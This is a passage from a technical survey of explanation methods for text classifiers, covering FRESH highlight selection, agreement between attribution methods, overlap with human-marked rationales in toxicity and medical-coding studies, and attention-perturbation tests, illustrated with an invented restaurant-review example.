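The clearest difference is on SST, where contiguous spans chosen by attention scored 0.81 and those chosen by gradients 0.70. Each figure varied by no more than 0.03 across five training runs. A fifth of an SST sentence is only three or four tokens, so choosing the wrong ones lowers the score considerably. On MultiRC, gradients did better, with 0.67 against 0.63, and came within 0.01 of the score for the full text. On Movies, the two methods were nearly equal, perhaps because most stretches of 240 tokens from a film review reveal the reviewer's opinion.

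FRESH generally did better than the 2016 method, which trains its selector and classifier together, but the older method scored slightly higher on AG News, at 0.92. Training a separate network to imitate the selected highlights brought no improvement. Adding human highlights to that network's training data helped a little on Evidence Inference but not on MultiRC.

### Whether people can read the selected text

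Jain and colleagues then had people do the same task as the final classifier. For 100 texts from each of two datasets, three crowdworkers saw only the selected tokens, guessed the label and rated from 1 to 5 how easy the text was to read and understand. For comparison, the study also included highlights chosen by people and highlights chosen at random.

| Highlight | Movies, correct labels | Movies, readability | MultiRC, correct labels | MultiRC, readability |
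|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99% | 3.82 | 87% | 4.16 |
| FRESH, contiguous | 92% | 3.88 | 69% | 3.68 |
| FRESH, top-k | 87% | 3.63 | 65% | 2.50 |
| Random, contiguous | 84% | 3.80 | 65% | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered | 65% | 2.07 | 58% | 2.39 |

Readers rated contiguous spans from FRESH much easier to read than top-k tokens on MultiRC (3.68 against 2.50), but the difference on Movies was only 0.25. Random contiguous spans scored almost as high as those from FRESH, with 3.49 on MultiRC and 3.80 on Movies. Most of the readability comes from keeping neighbouring words together rather than from choosing the right ones. A high readability rating is therefore weak evidence that the scores used to choose the spans found anything useful.

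The 84% accuracy with random contiguous spans on Movies also supports the suspicion that 30% of a review is usually enough to reveal its sentiment. On MultiRC, people who saw even the contiguous FRESH spans scored 18 percentage points lower than those who saw the human highlights.

The crowdworkers saw only the selected words. Most highlighting tools leave the surrounding text visible, so a reader can see what lies between two scattered words. The study therefore probably overstates how hard top-k highlights are to read in those tools.

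### What the FRESH guarantee covers

The final classifier receives only the highlighted words, so it cannot have used any others. Jain and colleagues claim faithfulness only in this sense and state that the token scores need not reflect how the scoring model works. The F1 scores therefore don't show whether attention or gradients better explain the scoring model.

Suppose we applied FRESH to restaurant reviews, with the invented classifier as the scoring model and a highlight length of two tokens. For the example review, attention would select "food .", which doesn't show the final classifier whether the customer was happy. Many such highlights would lower the F1 score, even though the full stop does supply 0.3 of the scoring model's logit. By contrast, a list of sentiment words could select "superb" and lead to a high F1 score without using the scoring model.

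Even for the final classifier, the guarantee is limited. The scoring model reads the whole text, so its choice of words can encode the label. Suppose its attention always peaked at the full stop in positive reviews and at "but" in negative ones. A final classifier trained on one-token highlights could then predict the label from the token alone. The highlight would be exactly what that classifier used, but a reader could learn nothing from it about the customer's opinion. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot readily explain why a highlight was selected or how the final classifier used it.

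Chrysostomou and Aletras later repeated the FRESH experiments with more scoring methods. Attention did better than gradient × input with top-k selection, but contiguous selection narrowed the gap. On Yelp, with 10% of each review kept, top-k selection gave an F1 of 0.90 for attention and 0.71 for gradient × input, while contiguous selection gave 0.82 for both. Comparisons of scoring methods in FRESH therefore depend on the selection rule. The best method overall was weight × gradient, which reached 0.94 on Yelp with top-k.

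They also report large gains from contiguous selection for integrated gradients. Those figures are unreliable, because on SST, IMDb and Yelp every one of them is identical to another method's figure, including the standard deviation.

The same study checked whether methods that do well in FRESH also do well in tests that delete the highlighted text, or keep only that text, and measure the original classifier's output. It found no consistent relationship. The rank correlations ranged from −0.67 to 0.97, and only 4 of 36 were statistically significant. Each correlation compared just five methods, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The results still show that FRESH scores are not a substitute for testing the original classifier directly.

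### Choosing the method, length and type for each text

A single rule for a whole dataset may suit some texts badly. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) choose the highlight separately for each text. They compute scores with several methods and create candidate highlights of different lengths, both top-k and contiguous. They then mask each candidate in turn, rerun the classifier and keep the candidate that changes the output most when masked.

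Suppose the candidates in the restaurant review are "food .", chosen by attention, and "superb food", chosen by the gradient norm. Deleting "food ." lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.73 to 0.66, while deleting "superb food" lowers it to 0.46, so the procedure would keep "superb food".

The main experiments measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions and ignores the direction of the change. Deleting "Slow service" would raise the predicted class's probability to 0.88, a smaller change than deleting "superb food" would cause. But in a review with a more influential complaint, the procedure could highlight evidence against the predicted label. The paper also tests using the fall in the predicted class's probability, which avoids this problem.

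On four datasets, the most flexible version had higher comprehensiveness than any fixed combination. On MultiRC, its comprehensiveness was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for the best fixed combination. Most of the benefit there came from choosing the scoring method. With top-k highlights, choosing only the length raised comprehensiveness from 0.42 to 0.46, while choosing only the method raised it to 0.59. Highlights with flexible lengths were also shorter, averaging 15% of the text on MultiRC instead of 20%.

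Some of this gain arises because the procedure selects highlights by nearly the same deletion test that comprehensiveness uses. Trying many candidates also helps. Six scoring methods, ten lengths and two types give 120 candidates per passage, and the best of 120 random highlights would also beat a typical random one. Measuring how much the token scores add would require a comparison with the best of 120 random highlights for each passage.

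Sufficiency, which the procedure does not optimise, got worse. The most flexible version scored below the best fixed combination on all four datasets (higher is better on the paper's scale). On Evidence Inference, it scored 0.49, compared with 0.85 for the best fixed combination. Shorter highlights probably explain part of this, since they give the classifier less text. Shanklin and colleagues prove more generally that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the explanation's purpose must justify the choice between such criteria, so selecting whatever scores best is not a neutral rule.

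In an example from Chrysostomou and Aletras, a classifier wrongly concluded that a medical treatment had significantly increased a score at 12 months. One highlight included the statement that there was no difference at 12 months, and a shorter one stopped before it. The shorter one looks like a better explanation of the mistake, but both received the maximum for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so these metrics give no basis for choosing between them.

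The procedure also changes what a highlight means, because one text's highlight may come from attention and another's from gradients. The highlights share only one meaning, which is that removing the highlighted span changes the output a lot. The token scores only suggest candidate spans, so a good result does not validate any one scoring method.

### Agreement on syntactic spans

Different methods may disagree about tokens but still point to the same phrase. If one method selects "superb" and another selects "food", they share no token, but both point to "superb food". Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, tested how often this happens. They used DistilBERT and e-SNLI again and compared six methods:

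- the plain gradient and gradient × input
- integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input
- Partition SHAP, the version of SHAP from their earlier study
- LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text

The spans were the phrases found by a syntactic chunker, with each punctuation mark as its own span. A method counted as selecting a span if it selected at least one token in it. For two methods, the agreement score works out as:

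agreement = 0.5 + 0.5 × (units both methods select) / (units at least one method selects)

The score is 0.5 if the selections have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. When peaks determined the length, the average score was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans. This means that, on average, two methods shared about 22% of the tokens that either selected, and about 38% of the spans.

Part of the disagreement on tokens was systematic. The researchers examined 1,963 determiner-noun phrases, such as "the ships". The plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of them, and in 899 of those, gradient × input selected the determiner. This may help explain why contiguous selection improved the FRESH results for gradient × input, since a run of adjacent tokens can include the noun even if "the" has the highest score.

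Larger units also overlap more by chance. Kamp and colleagues estimated chance agreement at 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for spans, which would put the methods 0.07 and 0.12 above chance. But those estimates assume four selected tokens per text, while the observed figures come from selecting peaks, which often yields more than four. For the two methods with the most peaks, the average number of selected spans rose from under four to between six and seven.

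A second test in the same paper gives a better comparison. The researchers shuffled each method's scores within every text and compared the shuffled scores with the originals, using peaks for both. The shuffled scores gave a chance level that averaged about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans. The methods were only about 0.03 above chance in both cases, so the apparent advantage of spans almost disappears.

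When the researchers required a peak to exceed the average of the positive scores only, the selections became shorter and chance agreement on spans fell to between 0.59 and 0.64. Agreement between Partition SHAP and LIME then reached 0.83, while gradient × input never exceeded 0.65 with any other method. These results suggest that certain methods do agree, but they don't support the general claim that using phrases resolves the disagreement.

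None of the six methods uses attention, so the study doesn't show whether attention and gradients tend to select the same phrases. Larger units can also make methods look less alike. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared pairs of related spans with pairs marked by people. Scores were 57% for attention, 39% for integrated gradients and 30% for Shapley values, against 34% for random pairs. When the comparison used single tokens, all four scores, including the random baseline, were between 75% and 79%. These scores measure plausibility, not agreement between methods, but they depend heavily on the unit of comparison.

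### Whether agreement indicates faithfulness

Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that agreement could serve as a proxy for faithfulness. They argue that a finding is more likely to be correct if different means lead to it, so if most methods agree and one does not, the majority is more likely to be faithful. On this basis, they speculate that gradient × input and integrated gradients were among the less faithful methods in their study. The weak results for integrated gradients came from a non-standard version that omits the final multiplication by the input.

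The argument requires methods that make independent errors, and many methods do not. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared five attribution methods and attention rollout on DistilBERT. Integrated gradients had rank correlations of 0.39 to 0.55 with Grad-SHAP, which is based on integrated gradients, but only 0.05 to 0.22 with DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. Adding several variants of one method to a comparison would so create a majority without adding independent evidence. Kamp and colleagues recognise this danger and note that a representative set of methods is hard to assemble.

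Two methods that favour the same kind of word, such as nouns, will often agree even when the classifier relies on something else. In the 2024 study, the methods that agreed most with each other also favoured similar kinds of words. The methods that agreed less gave roughly 10% of their top four places to punctuation. The researchers think the classifier is unlikely to rely on punctuation, because nearly every sentence ends in a full stop. But a model can store information about other words at a full stop, so an unusual highlight isn't necessarily wrong.

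A majority vote between methods can mislead, as the restaurant review shows. When each method selects three tokens, attention and the gradient norm both select "Slow", "superb" and the full stop, while gradient × input selects "superb", "food" and the full stop. "Slow" lowers the logit, so an explanation of what supported the positive label should omit it, as gradient × input does, but a majority vote would include it. Attention and the gradient norm agree because neither score has a sign, so neither shows whether a token raises or lowers the logit.

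Disagreement between explanations also doesn't always mean that some are good and others bad. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) found that several kinds of explanation for ChatGPT's behaviour had very similar faithfulness scores but disagreed strongly with one another. They may have captured different parts of the model's behaviour, but the paper also raises the possibility that all of them were mediocre.

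Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its correlation with other methods. They recommend having people check whether explanations match their intuition about the task, but that would test plausibility instead. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends combining agreement with other tests, since each has weaknesses. Agreement adds most to such a combination when the methods work in different ways, answer the same question and produce scores that overlap clearly more than shuffled scores of the same length.

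## Checking the spans against spans marked by people

In many studies, annotators mark the words in each text that justify its label, and a script measures how closely a method's highlights match those words. One set of marks can be used to score any number of methods, whereas the FRESH reader study needed people to read every kind of highlight. The score measures plausibility, and it depends on how the script counts partial matches.

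### Four measures of overlap

Suppose an annotator marked "superb food" as the reason for the restaurant review's positive label, while attention selected "food .". One of the two highlighted tokens is correct, so precision is 0.5. The highlight covers one of the two marked tokens, so recall is also 0.5. Token F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.5

Span F1 uses the same formula but counts whole spans. A highlighted span typically matches a marked one if the tokens they share make up more than half of all the tokens the two spans cover together, a ratio known as intersection over union. "food ." and "superb food" share one token out of three, or 0.33, so they don't match and span F1 is 0.

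Character F1 gives longer words more weight. Suppose people marked "superb food", which has 11 characters including the space. Highlighting only "superb" covers six of them and scores 0.71, while highlighting only "food" covers four and scores 0.53.

| Highlight | Token F1 | Span F1 | Character F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb food" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "superb food ." | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| "Slow service" and "superb food" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
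| "superb" | 0.67 | 0 | 0.71 |
| "food" | 0.67 | 0 | 0.53 |
| "food ." | 0.50 | 0 | 0.47 |

Span F1 is unstable for short spans. If the rule were "at least half" instead of "more than half", the scores for "superb" and "food" would jump from 0 to 1. Papers also define the measure inconsistently. Muscato and colleagues give a formula for it that is algebraically the same as token F1, but report 0.539 for one and 0.651 for the other on the same model. Their scores presumably come from the threshold rule they describe elsewhere in the paper.

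Average precision scores the ranking of the tokens, so nobody has to decide how many to highlight. It averages the precision at the rank of each marked token. Integrated gradients rank "superb" first and "food" second, which gives (1/1 + 2/2) / 2 = 1. Attention ranks the full stop first and, if ties go against the marked words, "superb" third and "food" sixth, which gives (1/3 + 2/6) / 2 = 0.33.

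A random ranking of these six tokens would average 0.53, so average precision means little without a baseline. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) used the measure on several datasets. People had marked about 10 of the 20 tokens in a typical tweet, so a random ranking would score about 0.55. They had marked about 56 of the 835 tokens in a typical film review, which lowers the random score to about 0.07.

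### Finding toxic spans

*From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a classifier trained only on whole-post labels could locate the toxic words. Three crowdworkers marked the toxic spans in each of about 11,000 toxic posts, and the reference spans consist of every character that at least two of them marked. The researchers trained two classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM with attention and BERT, to separate toxic from non-toxic posts, then highlighted the tokens whose attention exceeded a threshold chosen on development data. For comparison, they trained taggers directly on the marked spans.

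| System | What it learned from | Character F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Nothing | 7.3 |
| Lookup of words from toxic spans | Marked spans | 41.0 |
| BERT attention | Whole-post labels | 49.1 |
| LSTM attention | Whole-post labels | 57.7 |
| LSTM tagger | Marked spans | 58.9 |
| BERT tagger | Marked spans | 59.7 |
| SpanBERT tagger | Marked spans | 63.0 |

The LSTM's attention scored within 1.2 points of the LSTM tagger. Training on 80,000 more posts labelled only as toxic or non-toxic raised its score to 58.8, almost the same as the tagger's. This is useful because whole-post labels are far more common than marked spans.

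However, the scores make the systems look better at locating toxic words than they are. About 5,000 of the posts have no reference span, either because the annotators didn't agree on one or because the whole message is offensive, as in some sarcastic posts. The study scores such a post 1 if the system highlights nothing and 0 otherwise. A system that never highlighted anything would therefore score about 45%, more than the word lookup and only about four points less than BERT's attention. Separate scores for posts with and without a reference span would show how well each system locates toxic words.

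BERT classified posts better than the LSTM but produced worse highlights, so good classification doesn't guarantee plausible attention. BERT's area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks toxic posts above non-toxic ones, was 96.1%, compared with 90.9% for the LSTM. One likely reason for its worse highlights is that the researchers averaged the heads in its last layer, which mixes heads with different functions and ignores the earlier layers.

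Li, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *ToxiTrace*, worked with gradients on Chinese posts. Chinese models usually read single characters, so a word's score is split into pieces that mean little separately. The researchers trained an ordinary toxicity classifier, selected contiguous spans where its saliency rose and fell sharply, and asked the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to correct the boundaries. They then continued training the classifier with extra losses that concentrate its gradients on the corrected spans. One of these losses compares every toxic token i with every non-toxic token j:

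penalty = average over all pairs of max(0, g_j − g_i + 1)

Here g is the gradient norm. If a toxic token has a norm of 0.63 and a non-toxic one 0.30, the penalty for the pair is 0.67. The penalty is zero only when the toxic token's norm is higher by at least 1.

To select spans, they used an unsigned variant of gradient × input, which multiplies the embedding and gradient entry by entry and takes the length of the resulting vector. In the restaurant review, this gives 0.90 to "superb" and 0.58 to the complaint "Slow", which had a negative score under the dot product used so far.

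The test used 2,533 posts with marked toxic spans. A highlighted span counted as correct if its overlap with a marked span exceeded 50%:

| Method | Span F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Attention | 37.5 |
| Unsigned gradient × input, top 15% of tokens | 52.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 59.1 |
| Unsigned gradient × input, contiguous spans | 65.1 |
| The same after ToxiTrace training | 77.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4 |

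Contiguous selection alone added 12.8 points to the gradient scores, about as much as the new training did. The study did not apply contiguous selection to attention, so attention's low score may partly reflect how the tokens were selected. The study also reports character F1, but several of those values are inconsistent with the precision and recall printed beside them.

The training requires Gemini's corrections to the classifier's spans, but no spans marked by people. When the researchers used the classifier's own spans without these corrections, span F1 was 72.0. Without the gradient losses, it was 65.2, about the same as for the ordinary classifier. The improvement therefore came partly from concentrating the gradients on words already in the classifier's own spans and partly from training on Gemini's corrections.

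This training may also have changed which words the classifier relies on. For the retrained classifier, masking the selected spans lowered the probability of toxicity more than it did for the ordinary one, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it slightly, from 0.887 to 0.902. The comparison is imperfect because the classifiers selected different spans, and the retrained one's were probably longer.

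### Finding evidence for medical codes

Hospitals assign standard codes to the diagnoses and procedures in a patient's record. Software can suggest the codes, but a medical coder still has to find the supporting evidence in a document that may run to thousands of words. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of highlighting that evidence.

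The researchers trained a transformer on about 48,000 hospital discharge summaries. Its final attention layer has separate weights for each code, so these weights refer to a particular class, unlike ordinary attention weights. The test set had 61 summaries in which annotators had marked the evidence for each code. They chose each method's highlighting threshold on separate validation data and repeated the training ten times with different random starting values.

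They also proposed a combined score, AttInGrad, which multiplies a token's attention weight by its unsigned gradient × input. On the restaurant review it gives 0.18 to "superb", 0.12 to "Slow", 0.09 to the full stop and 0.03 to "food". The full stop drops from first place to third, and the highest-scoring pair of adjacent tokens becomes "superb food" instead of "food .".

| Method | Token F1 (%) | Codes with no highlight (%) | Token F1 after training attention on marked evidence (%) |
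|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 | 21.1 | 42.2 |
| Unsigned gradient × input | 31.6 | 9.5 | 32.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 | 5.2 | 32.2 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 3.0 | 43.0 |

Attention matched people's marks better than either gradient method, but it was less reliable. Its F1 had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across the ten runs, compared with 1.2 for unsigned gradient × input. For about a fifth of the codes, no token's attention exceeded the threshold, so a coder would have seen no highlight.

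Edin and colleagues traced much of the instability to tokens without letters or digits, such as punctuation and line breaks. These made up 32.2% of all tokens but only 5.8% of the tokens in the marked evidence. In runs where these tokens received more attention, both F1 and comprehensiveness were lower. Setting their scores to zero raised attention's F1 from 36.5 to 40.2 and AttInGrad's from 41.5 to 42.4. This narrowed the gap between the two methods from 5.0 to 2.2 points, so filtering out these tokens explains more than half of AttInGrad's advantage.

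They suspect that the model stores information about the surrounding text at these tokens, as it might at the full stop in the restaurant review. Nothing in training determines where the model stores it, so the location can change from run to run. If they are right, a punctuation mark can accurately show where the final layer got its information and still be useless to a coder.

The study also measured faithfulness. AttInGrad did better than attention on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It had higher comprehensiveness than the gradient methods but slightly worse sufficiency. The gain in plausibility therefore didn't generally reduce faithfulness.

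All the F1 scores are probably too low, because the annotators did not mark every piece of evidence. If a summary mentions hypertension several times, they may have marked only the first mention, so a method that correctly highlights a later one loses points.

### Which method the marks favour

Attention matched the spans people marked better than gradients did in medical coding, but gradients did much better than attention on Chinese posts. The position of the attention layer may explain the difference. The medical model's final attention layer feeds directly into the prediction for each code, and the LSTM in the English toxicity study also uses attention to summarise the text for the classifier. The attention weights inside BERT-style models, which did worse in both toxicity studies, are much harder to connect to the label. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also differ in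 language, task and selection rule.

Earlier benchmarks also conflict. Atanasova and colleagues compared gradient methods with methods that alter or simplify the input, using sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets. For BERT, unsigned gradient × input agreed best with people's marks. By contrast, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) found in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* that only two algorithms gave faithful explanations that matched human expectations. They considered the outputs of gradient methods and attention too inconsistent to be clearly useful for detecting hate speech.

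The conflict concerns gradients only, because Atanasova and colleagues did not test attention. Their favourable result also depends on how they reduced each token's vector to one number. When they averaged the vector's entries instead of taking its length, the gradient methods agreed with people about as poorly as explanations of untrained models, or worse. For gradient × input, the average ranks the tokens the same way as the signed dot product. Many papers mention this step only briefly, although it can make the same method look very good or very bad.

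They also explained the correct label rather than the label the model predicted. This makes sense for a comparison with human marks, which justify the correct label. But when the model is wrong, the score applies to an explanation of a label the model did not predict.

### Training attention to match people's marks

If attention doesn't match people's marks, developers can train it to do so. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, added a second term to the training loss of a BERT classifier:

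loss = classification loss + α × average over tokens of (a_i − r_i)²

Here a_i is the classification token's attention to token i in one head, and r_i is 1 if at least half of the annotators marked the token and 0 otherwise. The second term for the restaurant review, with "superb food" marked, is 0.27 before multiplying by α. It can't reach zero because the attention weights add up to 1 and the r_i values add up to 2. Its minimum is 0.08, when "superb" and "food" each have a weight of 0.5.

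On about 20,000 English posts labelled normal, offensive or hate speech, the method reached a span F1 of 0.539. The best earlier method scored 0.222, and attention from an ordinary BERT classifier scored 0.130. The trained head's span F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.572 as α rose from 0 to 100, while classification performance stayed nearly the same.

The stable performance suggests that users can have readable highlights without losing accuracy. But we would also expect stable performance if only the displayed head had changed and the classifier still made its decisions as before. The extra term applies to one of BERT's 144 heads, so the other 143 can continue to use the same evidence.

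The faithfulness scores were mixed. Comprehensiveness was 0.417, slightly below the 0.447 for ordinary BERT attention, while sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013. On Portuguese comments, the trained attention matched people's marks better than LIME did on a classifier built from the same base model, with a span F1 of 0.716 against 0.586, but its comprehensiveness was much lower, at 0.454 against 0.909. The two classifiers were trained separately, which may explain part of that difference. Still, the large gain in overlap did not bring a similar gain in faithfulness.

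The medical coding study supports the same conclusion. Training attention on marked evidence raised attention's F1 by 5.6 points, but raised the F1 of both gradient methods by less than half a point. Edin and colleagues argue that if the model had begun to use better evidence, the other methods should have improved too. They suspect that the training mainly corrected the attention weights. But only 181 training documents had marked evidence, so the experiment may have had little chance to change what the model relied on.

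### Annotators who disagree

These comparisons assume that there is one correct set of marks. Pavlopoulos and colleagues had five people mark the same 87 posts and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.65 on the 31 posts that all five considered toxic, but 0.48 on the full set, where people who disagreed about whether a post was toxic also disagreed about which parts to mark.

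Muscato and colleagues studied agreement between annotators in the English and Portuguese datasets that Eilertsen and colleagues used. The average intersection over union between two annotators was 0.35 for the English posts, equivalent to a token F1 of about 0.52. The trained attention scored 0.651 against the majority's marks. Matching a majority is easier than matching one person, but a score near 1 is not a realistic goal for such posts.

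A majority vote can also mix evidence for different labels. In one example, two annotators called a post hate speech and a third called it offensive. Only the third marked the insult "idiot", so the majority reference leaves it out. The word may be the best evidence for "offensive", but highlighting it lowers a model's precision.

To keep the differences between annotators, Muscato and colleagues gave each token a graded target based on how many annotators had marked it. On the English posts, one version of this training raised token F1 from 0.651 to 0.681. Training on targets that included every token marked by any annotator lowered it to 0.612.

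Their most surprising result was that using randomly sampled tokens as targets gave a span F1 of 0.557 on the English posts, higher than the 0.539 for majority marks. The paper doesn't specify whether the tokens were sampled from the whole post or only from words that someone had marked, and the second would make the result much less strange. The new runs also used a single random seed, while the majority figure is the same as Eilertsen and colleagues' average over five. On the Portuguese comments, random targets scored far lower than majority marks, 0.373 against 0.716. The English result is therefore a reason to distrust small differences in span F1, but not evidence that people's marks are worthless.

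People also disagree when they rate highlights directly. Five people rated the model's highlights on 40 English posts, using a scale from 1 to 5, and their agreement was low. For one sexist post, the plausibility ratings ranged from 1 to 4. The raters also scored faithfulness, although nobody can tell from the highlighted text which words a model used.

### Why a match does not show use

The newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" to identify posts about atheism, but no annotator would mark that word as evidence. An accurate explanation of the classifier would therefore get a lower score for highlighting it, while a list of religious terms would probably score well. Researchers can test for this problem by planting such a cue, because they then know which cue the classifier should be using.

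Medical images can contain such shortcuts too. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) studied brain scans. Earlier work on the same dataset had shown that a model can predict the tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour. They trained a classifier to give consistent explanations when an image was flipped or cropped. The most highlighted pixel then fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%. Of three faithfulness measures, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The experiment used images and a single attribution method, but the same reasoning applies to text.

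A classifier may also use the marked words together with others that nobody marked. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) compared the probability a model gave the correct label for a full text with the probability it gave for the marked words alone. For one film review snippet, the probability of "positive" was higher when the model was given only "the greatest family-oriented", so the unmarked words had lowered it. Across six tasks, BERT generally relied on unmarked words for support, while the newer ModernBERT was on average more confident without them. The same marks can therefore describe one model's evidence better than another's.

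They also trained models to identify the marked words, and found that how well the models did this appeared unrelated to whether the marked words alone were enough for the prediction. A model can learn which words people would choose without basing its label on them. Atanasova and colleagues also found that high faithfulness scores did not always come with high agreement with people.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human judgement to test faithfulness, and their argument also applies to spans marked by people. Edin and colleagues argue that when a model is wrong or relies on irrelevant words, an explanation can look plausible only if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its output. On such texts, rewarding overlap with the marked spans favours explanations that hide the error.

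### When overlap is the right test

When a moderator or medical coder only wants to find the relevant passage, how the classifier reached its decision doesn't matter, and overlap with the spans people marked measures success directly.

The best measure depends on how the highlights will be used. A medical coder may need only one word of the right passage to find the rest. In the medical study, attention highlighted at least one token in 53% of the marked spans and AttInGrad in 59%. The share of codes without any highlight fell from 21% with attention to 3% with AttInGrad. These figures are more useful to a coder than token F1, which penalises a highlight that begins one word late. Exact boundaries matter more if software will delete or rewrite the highlighted words.

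Systems other than the classifier can also produce the highlights. The best system for English toxic spans was a separate tagger, and Gemini did best on the Chinese posts. Gradient and attention highlights can be faster to produce. The ToxiTrace classifier processed its test set in about two minutes, whereas Gemini took about an hour and a half.

Marked spans are also expensive to collect. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to identify the primary site of a cancer from pathology reports. Adding 96,679 passages marked by specialists as extra training texts raised accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%, while adding the same number of labelled reports raised it to 90.3%. The marked passages improved the coverage of human-marked words only slightly more than the extra reports did. More labelled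 documents are the better investment for a team that mainly wants accurate labels, but a team that wants to locate evidence still needs at least enough marked spans to set a threshold and test the result.

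## Changing the attention weights to see whether the prediction moves

Overlap with marked spans can't show which tokens a classifier used. A more direct test is to change the attention weights, keep the rest of the classifier fixed, and see whether the output changes. In the restaurant review, replacing the six learned weights with equal weights of 1/6 leaves the logit at 1.0, because the plain average of the six values is also 1.0.

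Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, used tests of this kind to argue that attention weights mostly fail to explain predictions. Later that year, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the tests don't settle whether attention weights explain predictions. Both papers base their main conclusions on bidirectional LSTMs with a single attention layer.

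### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out effects

Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other token scores. One was the absolute value of gradient × input, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other was the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the output when one token is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of tokens in the same order and 0 when as many pairs disagree as agree. The ranges below cover the two classes in each dataset:

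| Dataset | Tokens per text | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradients, no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 20 | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
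| IMDb (film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

The last column shows results for a model that replaces the LSTM with a layer that processes each token separately. The correlations there are much higher, which suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the LSTM mixes information between tokens. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) supports this explanation, since attention in all its models agreed better with the importance of the intermediate representations than with the importance of the input tokens.

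Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out effects as ground truth, and they admit that nobody can say how strongly attention should correlate with them. They also acknowledge that many irrelevant tokens could add noise to Kendall's tau. But that noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out effects, which on average was clearly higher than the agreement of either with attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing.

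A single token can greatly affect the correlation for a short text. In the restaurant review, attention and the leave-one-out effects put six pairs of tokens in the same order and five in the opposite order, so tau is only 0.08 after adjusting for ties. All five disagreements involve the full stop, although attention also has several ties among the other tokens.

### Shuffled weights and weights chosen to differ

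Next, Jain and Wallace kept the LSTM's representations fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the tokens 100 times per text, and recorded the median change in the output. The change was small for many texts, even when one token had a large weight. In one negative film review, for example, the model gave much of its attention to "waste", but shuffling the weights typically changed the probability by only 0.006.

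The diabetes task was an exception. When the model had predicted that a patient was diabetic, shuffling the attention weights often changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few tokens indicate diabetes very reliably, so the prediction depends on giving them enough attention.

No shuffle of the attention weights can change the restaurant review's label. The logit ranges from 0.2, when the largest weights fall on the tokens with the lowest values, to 1.8. The label is stable because the positive values outweigh the single negative one, so most weighted averages of the values are positive.

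Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the learned ones while keeping the classifier's output within 0.01 of the original. The difference, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, was often close to its maximum of 0.69. For the film review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same probability of 0.01. Diabetes was again an exception, since the weights for positive predictions could change much less without moving the output past that limit.

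The restaurant review also has such alternatives. Giving "but" two thirds of the attention and "food" one third produces a logit of exactly 1.0. These weights diverge from the learned weights by 0.43, and a heatmap of them would show "but" as the main reason for the positive label.

The limit of 0.01 is less strict than it looks because it applies to probabilities. If a classifier's logit fell from 6 to 5, the probability would fall by only 0.004, which is within the limit. Some of the alternatives may therefore have changed the logit considerably. Applying the limit to the logit would avoid this.

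### Whether an explanation must be unique

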